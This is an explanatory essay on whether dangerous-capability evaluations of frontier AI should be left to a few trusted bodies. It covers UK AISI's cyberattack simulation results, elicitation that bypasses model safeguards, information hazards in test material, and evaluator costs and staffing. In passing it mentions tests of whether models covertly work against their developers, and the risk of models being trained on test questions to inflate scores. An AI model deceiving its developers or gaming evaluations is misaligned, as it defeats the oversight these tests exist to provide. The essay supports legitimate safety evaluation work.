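# Should a few trusted bodies run dangerous-capability evaluations of AI?

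## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what would consolidating it mean?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause large-scale harm. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, or AI systems that act against their developers. Developers test their own models, and a handful of government institutes, non-profits and outside firms test them too. An evaluator is any body that designs, runs or judges these tests. Consolidation means leaving the work to one evaluator or to a small fixed set, whether by law, by licence, or because nobody else gets access to the models.

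Consolidating evaluations can mean very different arrangements. A government with the sole right to write test questions about pathogens has much less power than one with the sole right to declare a model safe. Following one evaluation from start to finish makes it easier to see which jobs a single body could take over.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests the most capable "frontier" models for the British government. In spring 2026 it tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, could attack computer networks.

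Such work begins with a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm, by what route, and what an AI would add. UK AISI argued in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that evaluators cannot turn test results into an assessment of risk without one. In this case, the threat is an intruder who already has a foothold in a company's network and wants control of all of it. Evaluators use the threat model to derive a capability threshold, which is an ability that points to severe risk, that a test can detect, and that should trigger some action when it appears. UK AISI hoped eventually to fix in advance which scores would count as crossing each threshold. The field has been slow to reach that goal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that the criteria for passing or failing a test often remain implicit.

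For the tasks, specialists built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, on which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. The institute also has a suite of shorter exercises that test narrower skills, such as finding a flaw in a website. There are 95 of these, in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The simulation is longer because real attackers have to chain dozens of such steps together.

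The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. A model that fails when simply asked a question may succeed with better prompts, software tools or further training on similar tasks, or once evaluators have bypassed its safeguards. Evaluators who do too little of this measure what a casual user would get from the model, when the worry is a determined attacker. Results also depend on the computing budget. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, UK AISI says it caps its short exercises at 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time, and that the cap understates what they can do. It allowed 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and performance was still climbing at that limit. Evaluators will overestimate a model, however, if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score,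 so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) then completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

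Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten with about 31% to 83%. The rise from three to six could on its own be luck, though the Cooling Tower result makes that less likely. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, and left open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

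The last step is deciding who may use the model, and with what safeguards. Here Anthropic made that decision and supplied the stronger checkpoint to partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. UK AISI did not certify the model as safe or unsafe, and it considered the science too young for certificates in its early account of its methods. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would attach legal consequences to an outside assessor's finding. A licensed assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

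A biological evaluation follows the same order with different tasks. Evaluators cannot safely test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen by letting the novice try, so they rely on proxies. These are either questions with expert marking schemes or studies that compare people who have AI help with people who have only an internet search. Evaluators must then also show that the proxy tracks the real danger.

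### The steps that one body could hold

Setting the threshold, designing the test, running it, judging the result and publishing it are separate jobs, and one body could do any of them without doing the rest. Conventional risk management already separates some of them. As Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then gathers evidence, and then decides whether the risk is acceptable.

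Setting thresholds is probably the easiest step to centralise, because a legislature can write them into law. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors define a catastrophic risk partly by its scale, which must be at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers would still write their own more specific thresholds, subject to minimum requirements from a Commerce Department official.

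Test design can become concentrated even when anyone can run the tests. UK AISI gives away Inspect, the software framework in which it writes its tests, and any team can use it. But if fifty laboratories all run the same published test, they all depend on one designer, and any flaw in the test affects all fifty sets of results.

Running a test takes the model, sometimes in a version with some protections against misuse switched off, plus computing power and people skilled at elicitation. UK AISI's early scheme allowed a few days for light automated tests and several weeks for the deepest tier, in which domain experts probe the model at length. Many teams could run the light tests, but far fewer could staff the deepest tier.

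Competent people can disagree when judging similar evidence. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had extensive non-public data from Anthropic when it examined the company's account of how far AI was automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk had been low. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If Anthropic had been the only judge, outsiders would have had no second assessment of the evidence.

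Even when there are many evaluators, one party can control what is published. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its top-level conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers saw little of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

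An argument for concentrating one of these steps may be weak when applied to another. For example, the need to keep weapons information secret is a reason to restrict who writes and runs a test, but a much weaker reason to restrict who may argue about where the threshold belongs.

### Who evaluates today

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described a field with a few specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies. Their private examples were METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models covertly work against their developers), SecureBio (biological risk) and Irregular (cybersecurity). The agencies they named were UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, which became CAISSI later in 2026. Most other evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Even those with more access rarely saw a model more than a few weeks before launch. Developers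 took part voluntarily, and each negotiated its own confidential contracts with evaluators.

Some outside evaluators gained closer access to AI companies in the autumn of 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release. In September, leaders of several frontier companies committed to embedded evaluators, meaning outside teams with access much like an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give such access to a team from METR, was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations. Accenture is a new kind of entrant, and according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*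 (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Government evaluators also remain active, and UK AISI published a new evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late September. The field now has more money and at least one much larger member than in January, but very few organisations have the deepest access.

### Four routes to a small circle

A field can end up with only a few evaluators in four ways, which differ mainly in who could open it up again.

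One is a legal monopoly, in which a legislature reserves the work for a single body, most likely a government institute. Ending the monopoly would take another statute. Its appeal is that state evaluators can build national-security information into their tests. Brundage and colleagues, writing about auditing, which covers a company's security and governance as well as its models, argue against relying mainly on governments. They think that most governments struggle to keep enough specialists and to keep up with the technology, and that a state auditor would concentrate power over AI in one institution. They would have private auditors do the work while public authorities accredit and discipline them.

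A licensing system is open to any organisation that meets its standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license independent verification organisations, and every developer above certain levels of revenue and AI spending would have to retain one. How many organisations qualify would depend on licensing rules that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write. Licence-holders could subcontract specialised parts of an assessment, so some smaller evaluators might find work without a licence of their own. The bill is not law. The House referred it to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A rival draft from Anthropic would require evaluators only to register. Charlie Bullock, of the legal think tank LawAI, objected that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, as Stanciuc reported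 in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The third route needs no legislation. Developers decide who sees an unreleased model and on what terms, and if they all pick the same two or three evaluators, the effect is close to that of a strict licence without the public rules. Anthropic says it does not open its records to everyone because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A developer can add an evaluator by signing another contract or drop one by letting a contract lapse.

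A shortage of skilled evaluators can keep the field small regardless of what the law allows. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that AI companies and safety officials describe the research community as small and close-knit. Many firms evaluate AI systems for clients, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, but Booz Allen's head of AI complained that many evaluations look only at performance. Money and training can slowly ease this shortage. The routes to consolidation probably also reinforce one another, since an evaluator that gets access builds the skill it needs to win the next contract or, one day, the licence.

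### How few, and few at what?

A "few" evaluators could mean one or three, and the number makes a large difference to how well anyone can check the findings. Only the developer can check the findings of a single outside body, but people can compare the results of two or three if those bodies test the same thing.

If evaluators specialise, a field can have several of them but only one for each risk. This would happen if Apollo Research alone handled covert misbehaviour by models, SecureBio alone handled biology and Irregular alone handled cyberattacks. Compared with a single body for all risks, this arrangement would spread power and probably deepen expertise, but it would add no second opinion on any question. Today the work of government institutes and private evaluators overlaps, so coverage is not quite so thin.

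The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) touches on both dimensions. Its more than 100 signatories asked frontier companies to embed several evaluation organisations across a range of risk areas, and to encourage evaluators to share where their conclusions differ. A company could meet the first request with one evaluator per risk, but the second makes full sense only if at least two have looked at the same question.

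### The arguments on each side

The case for having only a few evaluators rests on four claims. Test materials about weapons can spread dangerous knowledge, so fewer people should handle them. There may not be enough experts or money to staff many competent evaluators. Each additional body that holds an unreleased model, especially one with reduced safeguards, makes theft or leakage more likely. And a few evaluators can keep to one standard, whereas a developer with many to choose from could pick the most lenient.

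Opponents of consolidation make three claims in reply. When everyone relies on the same one or two evaluators, a single flawed test can mislead them all. Companies, funders and governments also have fewer bodies to win over. And if one of only a few evaluators loses its budget, its access or its freedom to publish, much of the scrutiny of developers is lost.

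## Does spreading the tests spread dangerous knowledge?

To test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, an evaluator has to know a fair amount about how people build one, and some of that knowledge ends up in the test. Each additional organisation that holds the test could leak it, and nobody can take back a weapons protocol once it is public. This information-hazard argument for limiting the tests to a few trusted bodies is convincing for some test material but weak for most of the rest.

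The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogued such hazards but deliberately did not weigh them against the benefits of openness, so calling something an information hazard does not alone show that anyone should hide it.

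Three of his categories matter for evaluations. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a capable person could work out alone, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which facts are most useful for harm, even if they are already published. An attacker has to search through countless options, so a list of the promising ones saves a great deal of work.

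### What can leak

Answer keys are the most obvious data hazard. A question about why a laboratory procedure failed may reveal little, but the expert's answer key contains the fix.

Threat models are mostly idea and attention hazards, and the danger depends on how detailed they are. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give a sample threat model they think developers could publish. It describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier. An attacker would learn almost nothing new from this, but a version that named the technique and explained why novices fail at it would be much more useful to them.

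Elicitation methods are hazardous in a different way, because they work as well for an attacker as for an evaluator. A trick for bypassing safeguards may also work across several subjects. But a developer that learns a trick has leaked can often block it, at least on models it hosts itself.

Attackers can use published results to choose a model. Some people would look for that information. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) covered the company's September announcement that it had stopped attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. A developer can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model after a worrying result but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so results for downloaded models are the most awkward to publish. But publication also warns governments and defenders, and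 McCaslin and colleagues count the extra time to prepare among the main benefits of reporting.

Few people need all four kinds of material. Someone arguing that a model has crossed a threshold needs the results and a description of the test, but usually not the answer key.

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that each organisation holding some dangerous material leaks it in a given year with probability q, and that leaks are independent. The chance that none of n holders leaks is (1−q)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1−(1−q)^n. If q is 2%, that comes to 5.9% for 3 holders and 33% for 20.

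The 2% is illustrative, not an estimate of any real evaluator's security. Extra years raise the chance of a leak just as extra holders do. Over five years, that chance is about 26% with 3 holders and 87% with 20. The length of time matters because a method for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades.

But leaks may not be independent. If several evaluators store their files with the same cloud provider, one break-in could expose them all. For a fixed q, this kind of dependence makes the chance of at least one leak lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case where either everyone leaks or nobody does, that chance stays at 2% however many holders there are.

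Some holders will also be more careful than others. Twenty organisations that each have a 0.3% chance of leaking have a combined risk of about 5.8%, roughly the same as three organisations at 2%. A policy that only limits the number of evaluators could therefore do worse than one that sets a demanding security standard and admits every organisation that meets it. These figures don't show how many organisations could meet such a standard.

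The n in the formula is the number of organisations that hold the same dangerous file, which may be far smaller than the number of evaluators in the field. If 20 evaluators each held a different twentieth of a question bank, the chance of at least one leak in a year would still be 33%, but each leak would expose only 5% of the bank. The expected loss would be the same as if one organisation held the whole bank. This is less reassuring if a single question is enough to do serious harm, but that is probably not true of most question banks.

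### When one holder decides to publish

Some disclosures are deliberate and well meant. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

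This story is an example of the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can take an action alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. In the paper's model, an action has a true value V*, and each of N people estimates that value with some random error and acts if their estimate is positive. If V* is negative and each person has a probability p of wrongly judging it positive, the chance that at least one person acts is 1−(1−p)^N. This has the same form as the leak formula, with honest misjudgement in place of theft or carelessness.

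The effect can be large, even if no holder is selfish or biased towards publishing. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single holder would then publish wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one publishes is about 50% with 4 holders and about 97% with 20.

The curse is an incomplete argument for having few evaluators, though, because it depends on how many people can publish, and a rule can reduce that number without reducing how many people hold the material. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas proposed that members of a group keep their own opinions but leave the decision to an agreed person or institution, which they called "comply in action, defy in thought". As a precedent, they cite a group of biology journals that agreed to screen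 papers for information prone to misuse, after two studies that some people thought could aid bioweapons development. Twenty evaluators could likewise sign contracts that leave the publication of hazardous details to one panel. This would largely remove the curse if they kept to the contracts, but it would not reduce the risk of theft or accident.

A rule that gave every holder a veto would let the most nervous one decide, and too little would be released. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. Developers who can redact an evaluator's findings already have something close to a veto, and they have commercial as well as safety reasons to use it.

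It is also unclear how often the curse has done harm. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the idea, points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Their best-known case is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and none had chosen to reveal it. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought secrecy was shielding nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether that was a mistake. The case also shows a limit of keeping knowledge within a small circle, since the magazine's staff worked out the secret from outside.

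Finally, the curse applies only when publication is harmful. If an evaluator discovers that a widely used test is broken, the public is better off when many people are free to announce it.

### What evaluators share and what they withhold

Tests for nuclear weapons knowledge have the strictest controls, since governments already classify much of that knowledge. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, began trying to get dangerous answers out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Firstpost reported that year that Anthropic had not disclosed any findings.

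After a year of this testing, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and they used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. The two sides then had to test the classifier without the agency revealing secrets or the company handing over its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the agency confirmed which ones the classifier had labelled correctly.

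Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, which would leave only about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4% could still raise none in 80 harmless prompts. In real use, the classifier flagged some innocent conversations about Middle East news, which a further review step cleared. Outsiders can work out this much from the published totals, but they cannot check whether the prompts resemble what a real weapons-builder would ask.

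Even so, the arrangement seems sensible, because the classified knowledge stayed with the government while a less sensitive product made from it could be shared. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, takes almost the opposite approach. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote and published multiple-choice questions about knowledge close to dangerous knowledge, such as an earlier step or a component. Their first version had 4,157 questions and cost over $200,000 to develop. The conference version (2024) has 3,668, and anyone can run that version with free software (Inspect Evals, *WMDP*).

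Before release, experts flagged any question that looked sensitive, and the team dropped every flagged question. Two further experts checked each biology and chemistry question, because most of the concerns were in those fields. Lawyers then helped the team check the set against US export controls. The team removed 122 biology questions in all, about 7% of the number it would otherwise have had.

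Li and colleagues then used those 122 questions as a private test. They ran two models on the private and public questions, before and after a procedure meant to erase hazardous knowledge, and the models scored about the same on both sets. A public proxy can therefore sometimes substitute for a secret test, though two models from 2023 are weak evidence and current models are much stronger.

Keeping an answer key secret protects less once a freely available model can answer the questions. One of the two models in the same experiment, Yi-34B, was free to download and scored 76% on the public biology questions, where guessing would give 25%. It did about as well on the private set, so anyone with a copy could already get most of those answers from it. The filtering still had some value, because picking the right option from four is easier than producing the answer unaided, and a list of the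 most hazardous questions is an attention hazard even when the answers are already available.

Developers keep many of their own biology tests private. McCaslin and colleagues cite a controlled trial in which Anthropic measured how much its models helped people plan and acquire biological weapons. They warn that such results are worth less if outsiders cannot examine the method. Developers also change public tests. OpenAI made a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols harder and more realistic by making it open-ended. Outsiders can follow such changes only if the company documents them well.

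Their proposed remedy is STREAM, a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests. It asks developers to state, among other things:

- which threat a test addresses, and which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent;
- how many questions there are, who wrote the marking scheme, and how graders applied it;
- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards and elicitation methods;
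- how well humans do on the same test, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results mean.

STREAM also calls for a sample question and answer, but lets developers black out the dangerous parts. Its own example hides the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps, but shows what the question demands, how long the hidden passages are, and that the question is of about average difficulty. Where even this would reveal too much, the developer can give the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Developers lose no marks for this. Several developers shared many details with national institutes before the standard existed, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

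STREAM therefore needs at least one trusted body that can see everything, and it gives a much larger group enough information to criticise a test's design. It grades only reporting, so a bad test can still score well if the developer describes it fully. That is reasonable, since a full description lets other people find out that the test is bad.

### What secrecy costs

Flaws in a secret test can go unnoticed for a long time because outsiders cannot rerun it. The answer key may contain a mistake, or the questions may measure something that hardly matters in a real laboratory. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, see replication by several independent groups as a way to advance the science of evaluation. Li and colleagues complained that private tests also held back research on making models safer, which was one of their reasons for publishing WMDP.

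A similar formula to the one for leaks applies to finding flaws in a test. Suppose each competent reader has a 20% chance of spotting a particular flaw. The flaw then survives 3 readers about half the time, but 20 readers only about 1% of the time. This calculation is as artificial as the one for leaks, and readers with the same training may well miss the same things. Still, extra readers make an undiscovered flaw less likely, as well as making a leak more likely. Which effect matters more depends on what is in the file. A leaked protocol for making a pathogen more transmissible could contribute to a catastrophe, whereas a leaked question about routine laboratory troubleshooting would only need to be replaced.

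People can also read sensitive information without holding a copy of it. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of an auditing team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. No copy would leave the building, so the number of holders would not grow with each reader. Readers could still remember what they read, so this lowers q without making it zero. Brundage and colleagues would also publish redacted audit reports and give full ones to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

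Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. An evaluator that conspicuously removes one line of biological research from its public reports could draw attention to it.

### Which risks the argument covers

The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons. Much of the important knowledge is classified, so only people with security clearance can work with it. Letting a government agency hold the tests therefore adds few new restrictions.

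In biology, this concern applies to only part of the work. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating the need for security clearances, since much of biological evaluation tests abilities that are not sensitive in themselves, such as how well a model gives guidance on laboratory methods. The WMDP filtering also suggests this, but the WMDP team set out to write questions that were safe to publish, so the 7% figure doesn't show how much of a more realistic test would be hazardous. Very few people should have access to detailed protocols and little-known facts about particular pathogens. Chemistry is probably similar, because the WMDP team thought its chemistry questions needed the same extra checks.

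The argument is weaker for cybersecurity. Defenders need most of the same knowledge as attackers, and Li and colleagues worried that removing it from models could hurt both equally. The main exceptions are unrepaired flaws in real software and the secret methods of intelligence agencies. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the US National Security Agency has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, and these exceptions may be one reason why. A software flaw also poses little danger once people have installed the repair, so secrecy about it can usually be temporary.

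The argument is very weak for tests of whether models deceive their developers or can automate AI research, because a leaked test would not teach anyone to make a weapon. Evaluators have another reason to keep these tests private, because a developer could train a model on the questions and get an inflated score. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against this kind of gaming. But this risk is a reason to have several evaluators with separate private tests, so that a leak from one leaves the others' tests usable.

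## Are there enough experts and money for more than a few evaluators?

Each evaluator with its own private tests would need specialists, computing power and sometimes a laboratory. Supporters of limiting the work to a few trusted bodies doubt that the field can supply enough of these for more evaluators. Few people know both how virologists work in the lab and how to get the best out of a language model. Many costs are also fixed, so a test environment costs about the same to build whether one organisation uses it or five do. If five organisations each built their own, the field would pay five times for much the same thing, and perhaps none of the teams would be strong enough for the hardest work.

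### What a serious test costs

In summer 2025 a METR researcher and the research group Active Site ran a laboratory trial to test whether AI helps novices do practical biology. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet. For eight weeks both groups attempted tasks such as rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. METR (2026) reports that AI seemed to help with individual steps but had no significant effect on whether people completed all three core tasks. This surprised many experts, because one model had already beaten 94% of virologists on written questions in their own specialities.

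The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. Written tests can cost as much. METR estimates the cost of one virology benchmark at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, a broader biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. Most of the trial's costs were fixed, and adding another AI model for the participants to use would have been straightforward. One shared trial could therefore serve three evaluators for not much more than $1.9 million, whereas three separate trials would cost $5.7 million.

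The extra money would still do some good. Two trials of this size would together have a margin of error about 30% smaller than one, and a second team might find a mistake in the first team's design. The METR researcher wants about two such trials a year and thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of talent rather than money, especially of people who can organise a large study.

Cyber tests are expensive to build too. The British government's contract register, Contracts Finder (2025), records a £999,600 contract with the Seattle firm SpecOpsInc to build simulated corporate networks for UK AISI. The firm had to supply the tasks, a worked solution proving each was possible, an automatic grader and estimates of human performance. Another £590,500 went to Hack The Box for networks that resemble critical infrastructure, according to Stotles' *Cyber Evaluations*, and a second notice on Contracts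 Finder (2025) lists £545,000 for a set of shorter hacking exercises. Together these come to about £2.1 million, which is about 3% of UK AISI's annual budget but would be more than a quarter of its American counterpart's.

### Budgets and staff

UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it in October 2026. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and has lost staff and its permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to the tax filing on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page. It now lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides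 its leadership and policy teams.

CAISSI's small budget is a political choice and doesn't show that the field lacks money. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend $1 billion or more over five years. Averaged per year, each company's spending would be at least 20 times CAISSI's budget. But much of that money would come from Anthropic, whose own models need testing.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, estimated how many auditors a public body would need by scaling the auditing staff of US regulators in other high-risk industries to the size of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. Scaling from aviation gave 600 to 900 full-time staff, from medical devices 100 to 200, and from cybersecurity at nuclear plants 1,250 to 2,000. They concluded that a jurisdiction like the US would need hundreds of auditors, with up to a dozen people gathering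 evidence on a single threat.

Stein and colleagues call this a rough first estimate. The nuclear figure is scaled up from only 40 people, and a model that earns ten times as much does not take ten times as long to test. The figure of a dozen people per threat is probably more useful. At that rate, METR's technical staff could cover two threats at a time and UK AISI's about eight. Covering four threats at five developers at once would take 240 people. If this is roughly right, the existing evaluators would need to recruit even if they all merged, though a merger would save some duplicated work.

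### Competing with the companies under test

Recruiting is hard because AI companies want the same people. Elizabeth Barnes, who leads METR, has said that hiring excellent researchers and engineers is the central constraint on its work, and that soaring pay at AI companies makes it harder. None of the employees named in METR's 2024 tax filing received more than about $275,000. On its *Careers* page, METR now promises base salaries competitive with the top AI labs, but base salaries don't include shares, which can be a large part of pay at AI companies.

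Share ownership also reduces the number of independent experts. Many people with the right experience have worked for a frontier developer and still own part of it, so they would gain if it did well in a test. Government evaluators recruit from the same companies. UK AISI's chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Such experience is valuable to an evaluator and does not mean that someone still holds shares, but these careers show how much the staff of evaluators and developers overlap.

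Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want a cooling-off period for anyone who moves between a company and an auditor. A cooling-off period, though, keeps out the people whose knowledge is most up to date. An evaluator could instead let a former OpenAI employee test only other companies' models, but if she has kept her OpenAI shares, she may gain from a rival's bad result. A large evaluator can move someone with a conflict of interest to other work more easily than a team of five can, which is a modest reason to prefer fewer, bigger evaluators.

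### What happened when the EU made its medical-device testers requalify

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a riskier medical device needs a certificate from a "notified body", a testing organisation approved by a national authority. The EU adopted stricter rules in 2017, and every notified body had to qualify again to certify devices under them. At first, fewer qualified than had worked under the old rules. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025), from the notified bodies' own association, counts 18 qualified bodies in 2020, 25 in 2021 and 42 in 2023. There were 53 by March 2026, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), funded by the European Commission.

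Manufacturers filed applications under the new rules much faster than notified bodies issued certificates. By October 2022 there were 8,120 applications and 1,990 certificates. By February 2026 there were 32,898 and 18,010. The difference overstates the backlog, because the application totals include failed and withdrawn applications and requests to change existing certificates.

The waiting times are easier to interpret. In February 2026, 62% of the notified bodies that had issued such certificates said a new one for a manufacturer's quality system took 13 to 18 months from contract signing. For certificates that also covered a particular product, 51% gave the same range and 31% said 19 to 24 months.

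A shortage of testers explains only part of this. GMP Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* attributes 58% of certification time in early 2025 to manufacturers and 42% to notified bodies. On that split, an 18-month wait includes about seven and a half months with the notified body. Manufacturers also submitted incomplete paperwork. The Austrian National Public Health Institute found that only 14 of 52 notified bodies considered more than half of their submissions complete. Lack of resources made up only about 6% of the reasons notified bodies gave for refusing applications, though a body short of staff may take longer over applications instead of refusing them. The rules were also a burden. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of device companies had cut their product ranges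 to cope with them.

New notified bodies don't account for most of the recovery either. Between October 2023 and October 2025, the number of notified bodies rose by about a quarter, from 41 to 52, while the number of certificates issued per year nearly doubled, from about 3,600 to about 7,000. Some of that rise may come from old applications finally being completed, and a few bodies changed how they counted. But a handful of large bodies clearly issue most of the certificates. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) reports 17,260 certificates from 41 members, of which 33 had issued fewer than 300 each and half had issued 68 or fewer.

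When the EU raised its standard for testers, the pool shrank and took years to rebuild. A compulsory licence for AI evaluators, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, could cause a similar shortage if it took effect before enough evaluators were licensed. Four frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, so a 13-month wait could outlast several generations of models. A regulator facing such a wait would probably accept thin checks rather than delay every release. The queue should be much shorter in AI, since there are only a few frontier developers, whereas EU notified bodies have had tens of thousands of applications. A regulator could shorten it further by giving existing evaluators provisional licences and tightening the standard in steps.

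### Making scarce experts go further

Evaluators can share experts without merging. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditor without the right expertise could subcontract part of the work or join a consortium, in which several organisations carry out one assessment. For example, an evaluator that specialises in AI agents could hold the contract with the developer and bring in virologists for the biology.

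UK AISI already buys much of its expertise from outside. Besides the contracts for simulated networks, it gave Rethink Priorities UK a £5 million contract for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities, according to Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Stotles' *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration* records a £2.3 million contract to run a fund that obtains dangerous-capability evaluations from outsiders. If the best-funded government evaluator needs this much outside help, much of the relevant expertise must lie outside a few trusted bodies.

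But sharing does not create new experts. If two consortia hire the same virologist to write their questions, the second assessment adds less than it seems to. And a consortium that included every specialist would leave nobody outside to check its work. It therefore makes most sense to share laboratories, simulated networks and software, but have separate teams interpret the results. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on a large scale, for others to use, including at least one government unit.

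Universities employ many of the biologists and chemists that evaluators need. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts from academia and private firms, with contracts agreed in advance so they can start quickly when work surges. It is unclear how many academics would join, and most would need a partner who knows how to elicit a model's abilities. Academics could still supply the threat models and marking schemes, the work most affected by a shortage of biologists.

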